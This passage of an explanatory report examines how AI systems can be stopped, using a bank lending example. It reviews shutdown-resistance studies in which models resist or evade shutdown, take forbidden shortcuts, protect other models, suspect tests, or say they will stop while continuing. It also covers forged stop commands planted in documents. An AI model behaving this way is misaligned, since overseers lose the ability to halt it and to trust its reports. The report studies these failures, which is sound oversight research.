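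The planted requests in the table show the same weakness without any conversation. If a loan applicant hid a line in her payslip stating that a human overseer had ordered an emergency halt, an agent as compliant as Gemini 3.1 Pro was in that test would usually stop, and one applicant could hold up everyone's loans. Claude Fable 5 hardly ever fell for the planted requests, but without a signature check it also ignored 23 per cent of the genuine ones. Genuine and planted requests were both just text, so its caution about planted requests made it likely to miss genuine ones.

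The bank's software therefore has to authenticate a stop command. With a digital signature, the officer's device uses a secret key to compute a code from her message, and the bank's software uses a matching public key to confirm that only the holder of the secret key could have produced the code, so copying her name is not enough to forge a command. The signed message should also identify the agent and the time, or somebody who intercepted Monday's stop command could send it again on Thursday.

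Most models failed far less often when they were offered the signature check, though the check may not account for the whole difference, because the same instructions also named the trusted operator and gave the agent an explicit way to stop. Agents could also skip the check. On the command-line tasks, the most common reason models gave for carrying on was that the request looked suspicious. Most of these cases came from Qwen, which could have run the check to find out whether the request was genuine but seldom did.

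The bank should therefore have the harness verify the signature and enforce the halt, because an agent may agree to stop but be unable to. Under pressure from another researcher, Ash said more than a dozen times that it had finished responding, then replied to the next person who wrote, because nothing in its software let it stop processing messages.

Strict authentication also prevents a cleaner or customer without a key from halting the system when they see something going wrong. The bank could respond to any credible warning by pausing large payments for a few minutes while someone with a key investigates.

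### Self-preservation, unfinished work or confusion?

"Resistance" in these experiments describes what a model does, and researchers disagree about the cause. The model might have a general tendency to keep itself running, it might avoid shutdown only because stopping would leave its task unfinished, or it might have received conflicting instructions and followed the wrong one. The bank needs to know which, because clearer instructions would fix the problem if the cause is conflicting instructions, while a general tendency could show up in any situation nobody wrote an instruction for.

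DeepMind's results fit best with the explanation that the models were confused. They stopped resisting when they were told which instruction took priority, and didn't start again when they were threatened with being wiped and replaced, which should have provoked any tendency towards self-preservation. Models also complied after they had submitted their answers. Palisade's and DeepMind's researchers agree more on this than the headlines suggested, since both attribute much of the behaviour to something like a drive to complete the task.

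*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) separated some of these causes by changing one condition at a time. It gave ten models office-like tasks with an approved procedure and a shortcut, such as interfering with a scheduled shutdown or taking another team's budget. Models took the shortcut in 5.1 per cent of 1,680 runs. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro together accounted for two thirds of these cases, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 never took the shortcut.

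When the researchers blocked the approved procedure, the rate at which models took the shortcut rose from 1.9 to 17.6 per cent. In a high-stakes version of the task, adding a threat to the model's existence lowered the rate by half a percentage point. When the shortcut was allowed, models took it less often if it was useless for the task than if it was useful. These results suggest that models took the shortcut to finish the task. Their own words also support this, linking the shortcut to the task in 78 of the 83 cases that the researchers' audit confirmed.

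One reader of DeepMind's post objected that a model may still work out that staying on helps with its task, and obey a clear instruction only because it gives the instruction more weight for now. Developers can tell a model not to resist shutdown, but they can't list every other harmful action that might help with some task. A member of the DeepMind team replied that narrow reasoning is enough to explain the results: shutdown gets in the way of the task the user has set. The results are therefore no evidence of a general habit of self-preservation, the team member said. The reader answered that this narrow reasoning is already worrying, because a more capable model will find that it applies to more and more tasks.

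That is a serious objection. When an officer's stop command fails, it makes little difference to them whether the agent was protecting itself or trying to finish a mortgage. DeepMind's perfect scores also don't rule out a weak preference for staying on, because an instruction strong enough to produce 100 per cent compliance would hide it.

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, by Yujin Potter, Dawn Song and colleagues (2026), provides the strongest evidence against the view that models resist shutdown only to complete their tasks. All eight models tested, including GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, sometimes acted to protect themselves or another AI model from shutdown, although nobody had given them that goal. According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), a Google DeepMind team had found that sabotage for self-preservation almost disappeared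 when prompts did not stress the importance of the goal. Song told the magazine that the peer-preservation prompts contained no such language. But protecting another model is different from protecting oneself, so the results are clearer evidence that models pursue goals they were not assigned than that they have a survival drive.

Behaviour alone rarely shows why an AI model acted as it did. UK AISI notes that a model might delete important material because of conflicting instructions or a misunderstanding. Obedience can also be ambiguous. In a test described second-hand in Live in the Future's *Rogue incorrigibility scales with capability*, Claude Opus 4.6 clicked the button that handed control back to its user, but its written reasoning showed that it planned to continue with the task. *Model Incrimination*, a paper on how to find the cause of worrying behaviour, recommends starting with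 a list of rival explanations that investigators can test against one another.

### When the model suspects a test

If a model suspects it is being tested, the result is weaker evidence whether it stops or continues. It may stop because it expects its obedience to be graded, or carry on because it treats the shutdown as part of the puzzle.

DeepMind's figures suggest that the puzzle explanation matters a great deal. Without advance warning, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to comply in about 930 of 1,000 runs, and in a third of those it wrote that the shutdown message might be part of the real challenge. When the researchers told it in advance to comply, it failed in about 160 runs, and it raised this suspicion in 89 per cent of them. Failures without any written sign of the suspicion therefore fell from roughly 620 to fewer than 20, though written reasoning is an imperfect guide to why a model acted.

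More realistic tests help only partly. Biyani and colleagues had two other models estimate how likely each transcript was to come from a test. The command-line transcripts scored 0.975 out of 1. The developers' recordings scored 0.43 before the stop request and 0.79 with it, so the request itself made them look much more like tests. However, genuine transcripts from ordinary use scored about the same, at 0.81. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found clear remarks about being tested in only 11 of their 1,680 transcripts, but a model can recognize a test without writing that it has.

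Low failure rates are therefore weaker evidence than they appear. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings, and that readers should weigh such results alongside the findings on test awareness. The bank could get better evidence by sending its own lending agent signed stop commands at random moments during real work and checking whether any actions followed each command.

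## Can human operators use the power to stop well and in time?

A model that always stops on command still runs until somebody sends the command. To prevent harm, a person has to notice that something is wrong, understand it well enough to suspect the system, decide to stop it, and act, all before the harm occurs. Even trained people with a working stop control in front of them regularly fail at one of these steps.

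### How long a stop takes

In the original lending fault, the officer noticed the trouble at 10:20. Suppose she then compares a few files to be sure, and the bank's rules require her manager's permission before she stops the service. The times are invented.

| Step | What happens | Time taken | Decisions meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | The officer sees a run of odd refusals | 20 minutes | 200 |
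| Understand | She opens some files and compares the names | 4 minutes | 40 |
| Decide | She rings her manager for permission | 5 minutes | 50 |
| Act | She logs in and presses the button | 1 minute | 10 |
| Take effect | The program reaches a safe point | Up to 6 seconds | 1 at most |

The service stops at about 10:30, after roughly 300 decisions. A faster stop button would make almost no difference, because two thirds of the delay comes before the operator notices a problem. If she could halt the service without permission, she would spare 50 applicants, and comparing the files after the halt instead of before it would spare another 40. An alert for mismatched names could spare nearly all of the first 200 applicants.

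An AI agent may act too quickly for an operator to stop it in time. An agent that pays out one approved loan every three seconds would clear a backlog of 60 in three minutes. If an officer spotted the wrong names after one minute and needed another two and a half to halt the agent, she would be half a minute too late to stop even the last payment. Perez describes a similar scenario, in which an agent sells an investor's holdings faster than the investor can read the confirmations. But an agent that waits hours for an employer's reply leaves plenty of time. The officer needs to halt the agent before the first effect she can't undo, which may come long after the agent has made its decision.

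A person may have very little time to intervene, as when a self-driving test car with an Uber employee in the driver's seat struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) takes the timings from the official investigation. The car's system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but misclassified the person for the next 4.1 seconds, including as a vehicle and a bicycle. It first predicted a collision with 1.5 seconds left and warned the driver with 0.2 seconds left, about the length of a human reaction. The driver, who had been looking down, took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact. The warning came too late for anyone to use, though a driver watching the road might have seen the pedestrian unaided.

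### Watching a system that usually works

The Uber car had driven itself for 19 minutes, during which the driver had nothing to do. The company expected its drivers to keep their hands just above the wheel and a foot just above the brake, because touching either would switch off the self-driving system.

People become less vigilant when they monitor a process that seldom needs them, according to research on human oversight that Perez summarises. People also show automation bias, deferring to a machine even when it is wrong. Some show the opposite, algorithm aversion, and overrule a machine that is right. On the morning of the fault, the loan officer might accept a refusal because the system is usually reliable. The following week, after the scandal, she might overturn sound refusals because she no longer trusts it.

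In *Human control of AI systems*, Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo (2024) describe how these problems make one another worse. An operator with little to do loses track of what the system is doing. Her skills fade, she becomes complacent, and she intervenes badly when she has to. Managers may then conclude that people are the weak point and automate more of the work, which leaves her with even less practice.

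Researchers draw their examples largely from defence and other dangerous work. After the American Patriot missile system fired on friendly forces, the US Army found gaps in training and procedures, and acknowledged that operators commonly lost track of the aircraft on their screens. In the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France flight 447 from Rio to Paris, the operators could not work out what had failed or how to respond. Researchers study these cases because they ended badly, so the cases show how supervision fails but not how often it does.

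People can also notice an alarm and misunderstand it. At DuPont's chemical plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014, alarms at 2:51 a.m. signalled high pressure in the equipment. According to Perez, the staff blamed a familiar problem with condensed liquid, which they believed to be mostly water. The cause was methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical, and the release killed four workers. The loan officer could make the same mistake if one of the credit agencies often sent its data late. She might see the unusual refusals at 10:05, blame the agency, and return to other work.

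### Approving five hundred requests a day

A human in the loop cannot drift off in quite the same way, because the process waits for an answer, but answering is tiring. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that users of an agent have to judge whether each step is accurate, safe and appropriate while also trying to get a job done. After many prompts, they stop paying close attention to what they approve, a problem known as approval fatigue.

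*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats human attention as limited. It compares a safety filter that sends a reviewer five actions a day with one that sends five hundred. If the first filter forwards only 80 per cent of the dangerous actions, but the reviewer reads carefully and catches 90 per cent of those, together they block 72 per cent of dangerous actions. If the second forwards every dangerous action but the tired reviewer catches only 20 per cent of them, the rest go through. These catch rates are invented, but they show how asking for more approvals can make a system less safe.

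Many users stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the agent's actions went through without individual approval, for example because the user had switched on a mode that allows everything. In 31, including some of the 80, the approval prompt didn't tell users what they needed to know. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises everything in the script. The figures come from problem reports, so they don't show what share of all approvals go wrong.

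A long record of approvals is poor evidence that the officer trusts the agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. Clicking "no" may not stop the agent, because developers design agents to look for another route when a user denies permission. An officer who wants the agent to stop has to halt it as well as refuse the request.

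*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) offers more encouraging evidence. It cites Anthropic measurements suggesting that experienced users approve actions automatically more often than beginners, but also interrupt their agents more often. These users seem to be moving from approving each action (in the loop) to monitoring the agent and intervening (over the loop). The measurements do not show whether they interrupt at the right moments.

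### Trained pilots and passing commuters

Pilots rarely abandon a landing when they are supposed to, even though nearly everything favours a good decision. They have the training, the authority, the controls in their hands and an explicit rule. If an approach to a runway is unstable, for instance because the aircraft is too fast or too high, they are supposed to break off the landing, climb away and try again, a manoeuvre called a go-around. Only about 3 per cent of unstable approaches end in a go-around, according to a 2017 report for the Flight Safety Foundation that Perez cites.

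Most of the other 97 per cent presumably ended in safe landings, and a go-around has risks and costs of its own. But each time a crew ignores the rule and lands safely, they learn that they can ignore it. A loan officer who lets three odd refusals pass, and later finds that all three were correct, learns the same lesson. Aviation has responded with automated warnings that pilots find hard to ignore.

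Untrained people may not use a stop button at all. On 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell near the bottom of an escalator at Davis station in Somerville, Massachusetts. His clothing caught in the machinery and tightened around his neck. The Albany Advertiser reported that surveillance video shows more than a dozen commuters walking past. The Asia Business Daily's *18 Minutes Until 911 Call* reports that the first emergency call came after about 18 minutes, and that a transit employee pressed the stop button more than 22 minutes after the accident. McCluskey died ten days later.

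The button was marked, and anyone could have pressed it. Perez notes that two riders pulled at McCluskey briefly before moving on, so indifference can't be the whole explanation. The riders may not have known about the button, or may not have thought it was for them to use.

The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders of the emergency buttons. In July the same escalator caught another rider's clothing, and the person just ahead hit the button (WHDH, 2026). The rider survived with a hand injury. The campaign may have helped, but two accidents are too few to tell. The person who hit the button in July was also on the same escalator as the rider, while many of the people who passed McCluskey were on a parallel staircase.

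A more prominent stop control is also more likely to be misused. Washington's transit authority once chose not to publicise its escalator stop buttons because it feared pranks, and put up prominent signs only after a rider was strangled. One British train operator recorded 219 malicious uses of its passenger alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes each.

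At Notre-Dame in 2019, people responded to the fire alarm, but the procedure delayed them. The fire system sent a short message to a monitoring room without saying exactly where the fire was. As Chiodo and colleagues recount, the employee on duty was on his third day in the job. He sent a guard, who climbed to the attic of the wrong building. The employee then rang his manager, who didn't answer. More than thirty minutes passed between the first detection and the call to the fire brigade. The loan officer also has to ring her manager, and if he is at lunch, her five minutes could easily become thirty.

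### What stopped AI systems that did harm

Perez's classification of AI incidents also shows how often anybody stops a harmful system. It covers the 1,480 incidents in the May 2026 version of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near-harms. Perez used 80 incidents to develop the classification rules and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classify the other 1,400. Each model read the database's summary and up to eight reports per incident, without access to the other's answers. The models recorded whether AI was central to the harm, what, if anything, stopped the system, and whether stopping it would have been feasible.

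Perez excluded 187 incidents in which AI was only incidental, leaving 1,213. In 972 of these, or 80 per cent, nothing stopped the system while the harm was going on. Withdrawing a product after the harm was complete did not count as stopping it. In one case from 2016, a security robot in a Californian shopping mall ran into a small child and then resumed its patrol.

Of the 241 stops, only 32 were technical cut-offs inside the system. Companies, regulators, courts and infrastructure providers ordered or carried out the rest. Among the 972 incidents without a stop, Perez classed none as impossible to stop. In 340 a stop was available and nobody used it, as on the escalator. In 632 a stop was possible in principle but absent, because nobody had the legal authority to require it or because nobody had built the technical means. The type of harm made a large difference:

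| Type of harm | Legal authority missing | Technical means missing | Legal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |

Better-trained operators would therefore have helped in a minority of these incidents. Even the count of 340 may be too high. In 273 cases, one model classified a stop as available and the other classified it as merely possible, and Perez counted it as available if no other rule settled the matter.

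Using language models to code the incidents let Perez cover the whole database, but the codes are not always reliable. The two models' codes matched in 80 per cent of incidents on what had stopped the system, and in only 60 per cent on whether a stop was feasible. Matching codes could also be wrong. Perez rechecked 24 cases where the codes matched, deliberately including hard ones, and changed the codes in five.

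The split between legal and technical gaps also depends on a rule that Perez gave the models. They were to class deepfakes and similar content spread through platforms as legal gaps, reasoning that the main thing missing was a duty to remove such content. Both models cited this rule in 249 of the 506 legal cases. In the extreme case where all 249 counted as technical gaps instead, the overall legal share would fall from 80 per cent to about 41 per cent. The contrast between types of harm would also narrow, because such content falls mainly under the three non-physical types. If all 249 cases fell under those types, their legal share would drop from 87 per cent to about 43 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for physical harm.

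The 80 per cent also does not measure how often attempts to stop AI fail, because the database collects cases where something went wrong. If an officer had halted the lending system at 10:01, probably nobody would have reported it.

### What a person who can only stop contributes

Chiodo and colleagues use the theory of computation to define how much a human adds to a decision. They model the system as an oracle machine, a program that can pause at certain points, write a question on a tape, and have an outside source, here the human, replace it with an answer. A question counts as a "real query" only if different answers can lead the program to different final outputs. The human may also write a stop symbol, which halts the program with no output, but this option doesn't by itself make a query real.

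This gives three kinds of human involvement:

| Arrangement | Real queries | At the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | None | The officer can let a decision through or stop it |
| Endpoint action | One, and the human's answer is the output | The program presents the case and the officer decides |
| Involved interaction | More than one, usually with no fixed limit | The program asks whether overtime counts as income, recalculates, and asks something else |

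In computability theory, endpoint action corresponds to a many-one reduction and involved interaction to a Turing reduction. Under trivial monitoring, the program computes a function g that does not depend on the human, so the result for any application x is either g(x) or nothing. For the applicant refused at 10:07, g(x) is "refuse". The officer can let the refusal stand or block it, but cannot use the stop button to produce the approval that the applicant should have had.

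Suppose 50 of 1,000 decisions are wrong, and the officer stops 30 of those, along with 19 of the 950 correct ones. The number of wrong decisions that take effect falls from 50 to 20, and the number of correct ones falls from 950 to 931. Under trivial monitoring, the number of correct decisions that take effect can never rise.

This follows almost directly from the definitions but leaves out much of what makes stopping useful. Once the officer has blocked a refusal, her staff can decide the case by hand, a step the formal model does not include. Stopping also demands less of her than deciding, because a person can often recognise an error without being able to do the task. Chiodo and colleagues themselves note that in a published set of ten design patterns for involving humans, none has a person abort the task instead of correcting the result. The theory also assumes that the human answers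 instantly, so it does not distinguish a stop at 10:05 from one at 10:30.

When the stakes are high, they recommend at least endpoint action and ideally involved interaction, which gives people more chances to spot problems and supply their own judgement. But they argue that involved interaction makes it hard to tell afterwards whether the human or the machine caused a bad result. They call this trade-off unavoidable, which seems too strong for short exchanges. If there were only three logged questions, the bank could rerun the case with each answer changed. That soon becomes impractical in a long conversation, where every answer affects the later questions.

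### Should anyone rely on the human check?

Ben Green takes the most sceptical position. In 2022 he surveyed 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. In Perez's summary, Green concluded that these policies make the algorithms seem legitimate by relying on a check that people cannot perform. Chiodo and colleagues add another part of the argument, that such policies leave an algorithm's basic flaws in place while shielding the agencies and vendors responsible. Green would shift the burden from individual overseers to institutions.

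At the bank, the directors might approve an untested update because an officer is watching the service. Without her, they would have had to test it, and a test with dummy applicants would have exposed the mix-up. Her presence could then leave applicants worse off. This is a reason not to rely on her, but she can still be useful with a stop button. If the bank tests its updates as carefully as it would without her, it is better off having her even if she catches only one fault in five.

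In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) warn against what they call the MABA-MABA trap, named after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers fall into it when they add a human to make up for a machine's weaknesses and assume that the combination will have the strengths of both. It may instead have the weaknesses of both, as when a fast system has to wait for a tired reviewer. *Humans in the Loop* takes no general position on whether people or algorithms should decide.

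Crootof and colleagues therefore want regulators to specify the human's role. The roles they list include correcting errors, slowing a process down, treating the people affected with dignity, and taking responsibility. An officer with six seconds per application can slow the process but can't correct its errors. To do that, she would need records, time and some grounds for doubt, such as the alerts described in connection with operator contestability. Once regulators have chosen a role, they should regulate the whole system, including its design, staffing and surrounding organisation. Crootof and colleagues give railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices as examples of where this has worked.

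Tsamados and colleagues argue that supervision suits modern AI models badly, because the models are hard to predict and people already work with them through constant conversation. They would replace supervision with teaming, in which control comes from people and AI systems working together and adapting to each other. A person who takes part in the work is less likely to lose track of it.

Teaming would suit an agent that spends a day on a £50,000 loan with an officer who knows the business. It would be much less useful for a service that makes ten decisions a minute, because working together on each case would mean hiring many more officers. Teaming also gives the officer more questions to answer, which could tire her, and makes it harder to tell who caused a mistake. She would still need a way to halt the agent when their cooperation broke down.

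### Letting the machine stop first

Perez argues that the safest design is sometimes a machine that stops itself and only then calls somebody. Chemical plants already work this way. When a sensor reading, such as pressure, crosses a set limit, the control system closes valves in a planned order. Engineers commonly arrange for a loss of power to have the same effect.

An automatic check for mismatched names would have halted the bank's service within seconds of 10:00. The officer would then have had to judge whether to restart it, but the service would have sent out no more wrong decisions in the meantime.

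The drawback of the check is false alarms. Suppose it halts the service needlessly once a week, for fifteen minutes each time. Over a year, about 7,800 applicants would have to wait. If the check also catches one real fault a year, it saves about 300 people from a decision based on somebody else's record. That is probably a good trade-off for loans, but it would be a terrible one for a service that answers emergency calls.

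Like alerts, automatic stops work only for faults that designers foresaw, and automatic intervention can be dangerous. Some aircraft can take control from the crew to prevent an unsafe manoeuvre. But flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX contributed to two fatal crashes before regulators grounded the aircraft in 2019. Perez describes the cause as a flaw in how the software interacted with a sensor, the pilots and the certification process.

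Another option is to give people more time. Perez proposes a delay between an instruction and its irreversible effect, such as holding a transfer before it settles. The bank could set the delay by timing its staff. If a stop takes half an hour from the first error, as in the table of the officer's steps, many of the payments would settle before she acted if the hold were only ten minutes. An hour would leave her a reasonable margin, but every borrower would have to wait an hour for the money.

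### Who gets the blame?

When human oversight fails, the nearest human tends to take the blame. Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the impact of a failure, as the front of a car does in a crash, and so protect the technology. Earlier work by Elish and Tim Hwang used the phrase "liability sponge" to make a similar point about legal claims. Companies therefore have a reason to keep a person in the loop even if that person cannot effectively control the system.

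According to Chiodo and colleagues, the driver bore all the criminal and civil liability for the Uber crash, although investigators had found a poor safety culture at the company. The driver was partly to blame, having allegedly been looking at a phone. But Uber had designed a job that required constant attention while giving the driver nothing to do, and a warning that came too late for the driver to use.

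Chiodo and colleagues cite four conditions for effective oversight, from work by Sarah Sterz and others: the person must understand the system, have the self-control to act on their own judgement, have the power to intervene effectively, and intend to do the job properly. These conditions are also a reasonable test of whether blame is fair. At 10:07 the loan officer had the power to intervene and intended to do her job properly, but she had no sign that the records were mixed up.

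Chiodo and colleagues point to British asbestos cases as one way to share liability. Some workers had breathed in fibres at several workplaces, and nobody could establish which employer's fibres had caused the disease, so the courts made each employer pay in proportion to the worker's exposure at its workplace. A court could similarly divide responsibility for the bank's 300 decisions. About 200 went out before the officer noticed anything, because nobody had built an alert. Another 50 went out while she waited for permission that the bank's rules required, and ten more while she logged in. Only the 40 that went out while she compared files resulted from her choice to make sure before stopping the service.

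## Which halts and inspections does the law require?

A court dividing responsibility for the bank's 300 decisions would need to know what the law had required of the bank, which depends on where the bank lends. Perez lists the United Kingdom among the countries with no binding AI statute as of July 2026, so suppose the bank runs the same service in Ireland. Two EU laws apply there: the GDPR, which protects personal data, and the AI Act, which regulates AI systems much as other laws regulate machines or toys. The GDPR already entitles applicants to an explanation, and the AI Act will require a way to stop the lending service, but not before December 2027.

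### The stop button, the logs and the duty to suspend

The AI Act's main duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Leaseurope, the European leasing federation, points out in its notice *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) that these include systems that judge individuals' creditworthiness. The Act divides the duties between the provider, who develops the system (here the software firm), and the deployer, who uses it (the bank).

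Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, watch for anomalies, and interpret, override or reverse its output. They must also have a stop button, or some equivalent control, that halts the system in a safe state (Article 14(4)(e)).

The Act's wording is open to interpretation. Overseers need these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", and providers have to build measures into the system only "when technically feasible". The Act doesn't define a safe state, so a provider might argue that a blank web page is one.

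Under *Article 26*, the bank, as deployer, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The bank required the officer to ring her manager before stopping the service, and the system made 50 more decisions in the meantime. That rule seems hard to reconcile with the authority requirement. Under Article 26(5), a deployer must suspend use of a system if it has reason to consider that following the instructions for use may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. It must also inform the provider and the national authority without undue delay.

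Perez objects that this leaves the bank to judge whether it has such a reason, and that the provider writes the monitoring instructions the bank must follow. If the instructions had told the bank to watch the share of approvals, it would have seen almost nothing unusual on the morning of the mix-up. The Act also treats banks as meeting the duty to monitor if they follow financial-services rules on internal governance. As worded, this exception covers only monitoring, so the bank would still have to suspend a system it had reason to think dangerous.

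*Article 12* requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, including those that help people identify risks and monitor the system. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, the logs must at least include certain details, such as the database the system checked and the input that produced a match, but the article sets no such minimum for lending. A log line such as "fetched credit record for applicant 71", written before any record arrived, might therefore satisfy the wording of Article 12 while hiding the fault. Deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, and banks must keep them with their other regulatory documents.

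*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that even full logs of inputs, outputs and errors are not enough, because many failures come from how people and systems work together. The bank's log might show that the service stopped at 10:30, but not that the officer had spent five minutes trying to get permission.

### The postponement to December 2027

These duties were to apply from 2 August 2026. In July, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act lists, including credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products.

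If a high-risk system is already on the market or in use before the new date, the Act's rules for such systems will apply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A bank that launched its service in November 2027 and left the design alone might never have to provide the stop control that Article 14 describes. The exemption also gives the bank a reason to avoid a redesign that might make the system easier to stop.

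The Omnibus also moved machinery, such as warehouse robots, out of the AI Act's direct requirements. The Commission must write corresponding requirements into the separate machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

National authorities gained powers over risky AI systems on schedule in August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 79*. Under *Article 79*, an authority with sufficient reason to think a system presents a risk must evaluate it. If the system breaks the Act, the authority must require the operator to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days. If the operator does too little, the authority can restrict or prohibit the system. But the authority can act against a system only if it finds a breach, and a lending system has few duties under the Act until December 2027.

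### Is there a right to an explanation?

Under the GDPR, an organisation may make a significant decision about a person without human involvement only if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can contest the decision, give their own view and ask for a human to intervene. This can lead to that one decision being reconsidered, but it doesn't stop the system.

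People also have a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In 2017, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* that this right covers only a general account of how a system works. The regulation mentions an explanation of a particular decision only in a recital, a non-binding introductory passage that helps courts interpret the law. Two judgments of the EU Court of Justice have since superseded much of their argument.

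The first, in case C-634/21 (2023), concerned SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. A lender refused somebody a loan after receiving a poor assessment from SCHUFA. SCHUFA would describe its scoring only in broad terms because it regarded the details as a trade secret. The Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. Otherwise, the scoring company would owe the applicant no explanation because it had decided nothing, and the lender couldn't give one because it didn't know how the score was calculated.

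The SCHUFA ruling narrows the "solely automated" loophole. If a bank's officer has six seconds to confirm each decision and nearly always follows the score, the bank will struggle to argue that she decided. But SCHUFA and the lender were separate companies, so a court would have to extend the reasoning to a bank that produces the score itself and has its own officer confirm the decision.

In case C-203/22 (2025), a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court held that the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of how the automated process worked and of its result. The company must explain, in an understandable form, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. Showing how far different data would have changed the result may be enough, but a complex formula is not.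 If the company objects that the explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides what the person may see.

The 2017 claim about the law on automated decisions is therefore no longer correct. Part of it still holds, because the right does not cover the algorithm itself or decisions that a human really makes.

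The right would be awkward to apply to the woman refused at 10:07, because it concerns how the bank used her data, and the bank had used somebody else's. If the bank followed the Court's suggestion mechanically, it might give her a useless figure of £68,000, worked out from the other person's record. The bank could instead tell her that the system had fetched the wrong record, without showing her that record.

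The AI Act provides its own right to an explanation in *Article 86*. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in the Act, and the decision significantly affects a person in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can obtain a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision need not be solely automated, so Article 86 would cover a decision by an officer who read the score and then made up her own mind.

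The European consumer organisation BEUC campaigned for this right. Its *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that without it, people refused credit or insurance by obscure algorithms cannot challenge errors or discrimination. But Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. An essay from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that the article may have limited practical effect because the GDPR still overshadows it.

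The postponement does not mention Article 86, so the article has applied since August 2026. However, the postponed rules include those that classify systems as high-risk, so it is unclear whether a refused applicant can rely on Article 86 before December 2027.

### Four questions for any rule on stopping

Perez proposes four questions for judging any legal power to stop a system:

1. What can people stop, at which point, how quickly, and with what side effects?
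2. Who may stop it, and how can others contest the stop?
3. What evidence justifies stopping it?
4. Whose knowledge counts when people start, check or dispute a stop?

The rules for halting and inspecting AI are much less clear than those for an escalator, which anyone who sees somebody fall may stop. Perez examined forty instruments for governing AI, including statutes, technical standards and company policies, and found binding requirements about stopping it in only seven.

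| Instrument | What stops | Who can stop it or order a stop | Main trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A high-risk system in use, or its sale | The deployer and its overseers; authorities can order withdrawal or recall | A risk, or a breach of the Act |
| California's AI Transparency Act | One licensee's use of a system | The provider, by revoking the licence | The licensee has removed the system's ability to label its output |
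| China's generative AI measures (2023) | Illegal content, or the service | The provider; regulators | Illegal content, or refusal to correct a breach |
| China's measures on human-like AI (2026) | The service | The provider; regulators | A major security threat, or refusal to correct a breach |
| Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | A running service | The head of any central government agency | Imminent harm to life or body |
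| Korea's Framework Act on AI | Conduct that breaks safety duties | The science minister | A breach found by investigation |
| Vietnam's Law on AI | A system in use, or its sale | Developers, providers and state agencies | A serious incident |

Only the EU Act, the older Korean Act and the Vietnamese law provide for stopping a running system. Article 14 of the EU Act requires a stop button, but no public authority may use it. Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, divides the responsibilities most fully. Developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident, and state agencies can also order a suspension or recall.

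Under Korea's 2020 emergency shutdown rule, a company that receives a shutdown request must comply unless it has good cause not to. But the minister can only recommend that companies build the shutdown function, so an agency could request a shutdown that a company cannot carry out. Korea's AI Act, in force since January 2026, mentions emergency shutdown only in a provision that funds research into how to implement it. Perez also doubts that a power spread across the whole central government could work in a real emergency. The bank's mix-up would probably not meet the threshold anyway, since a wrong refusal rarely puts anyone's life in immediate danger.

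The fourth question has much the same answer in nearly every legal instrument, because the law relies mainly on what the regulated firm knows. People can complain to an authority under the EU Act, but the authority need only take the complaint into account. Perez contrasts this with aviation and railways, where regulators also rely on companies' knowledge but can test it through independent investigators and compulsory reporting.

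None of the seven instruments fully sets out how several organisations should coordinate a stop, what they must preserve, or when they may resume. China's 2026 measures come closest on preservation. Under them, a provider that limits or stops a human-like service because of a major security threat must store the relevant records so that somebody can inspect what happened.

The figure of seven in forty slightly understates what the law requires. Thirteen of the forty are American state laws on companion chatbots, which have much the same requirements. Counting them as one instrument would give seven in 28, or a quarter. Nine others are technical standards or corporate commitments, which were unlikely to create legal duties.

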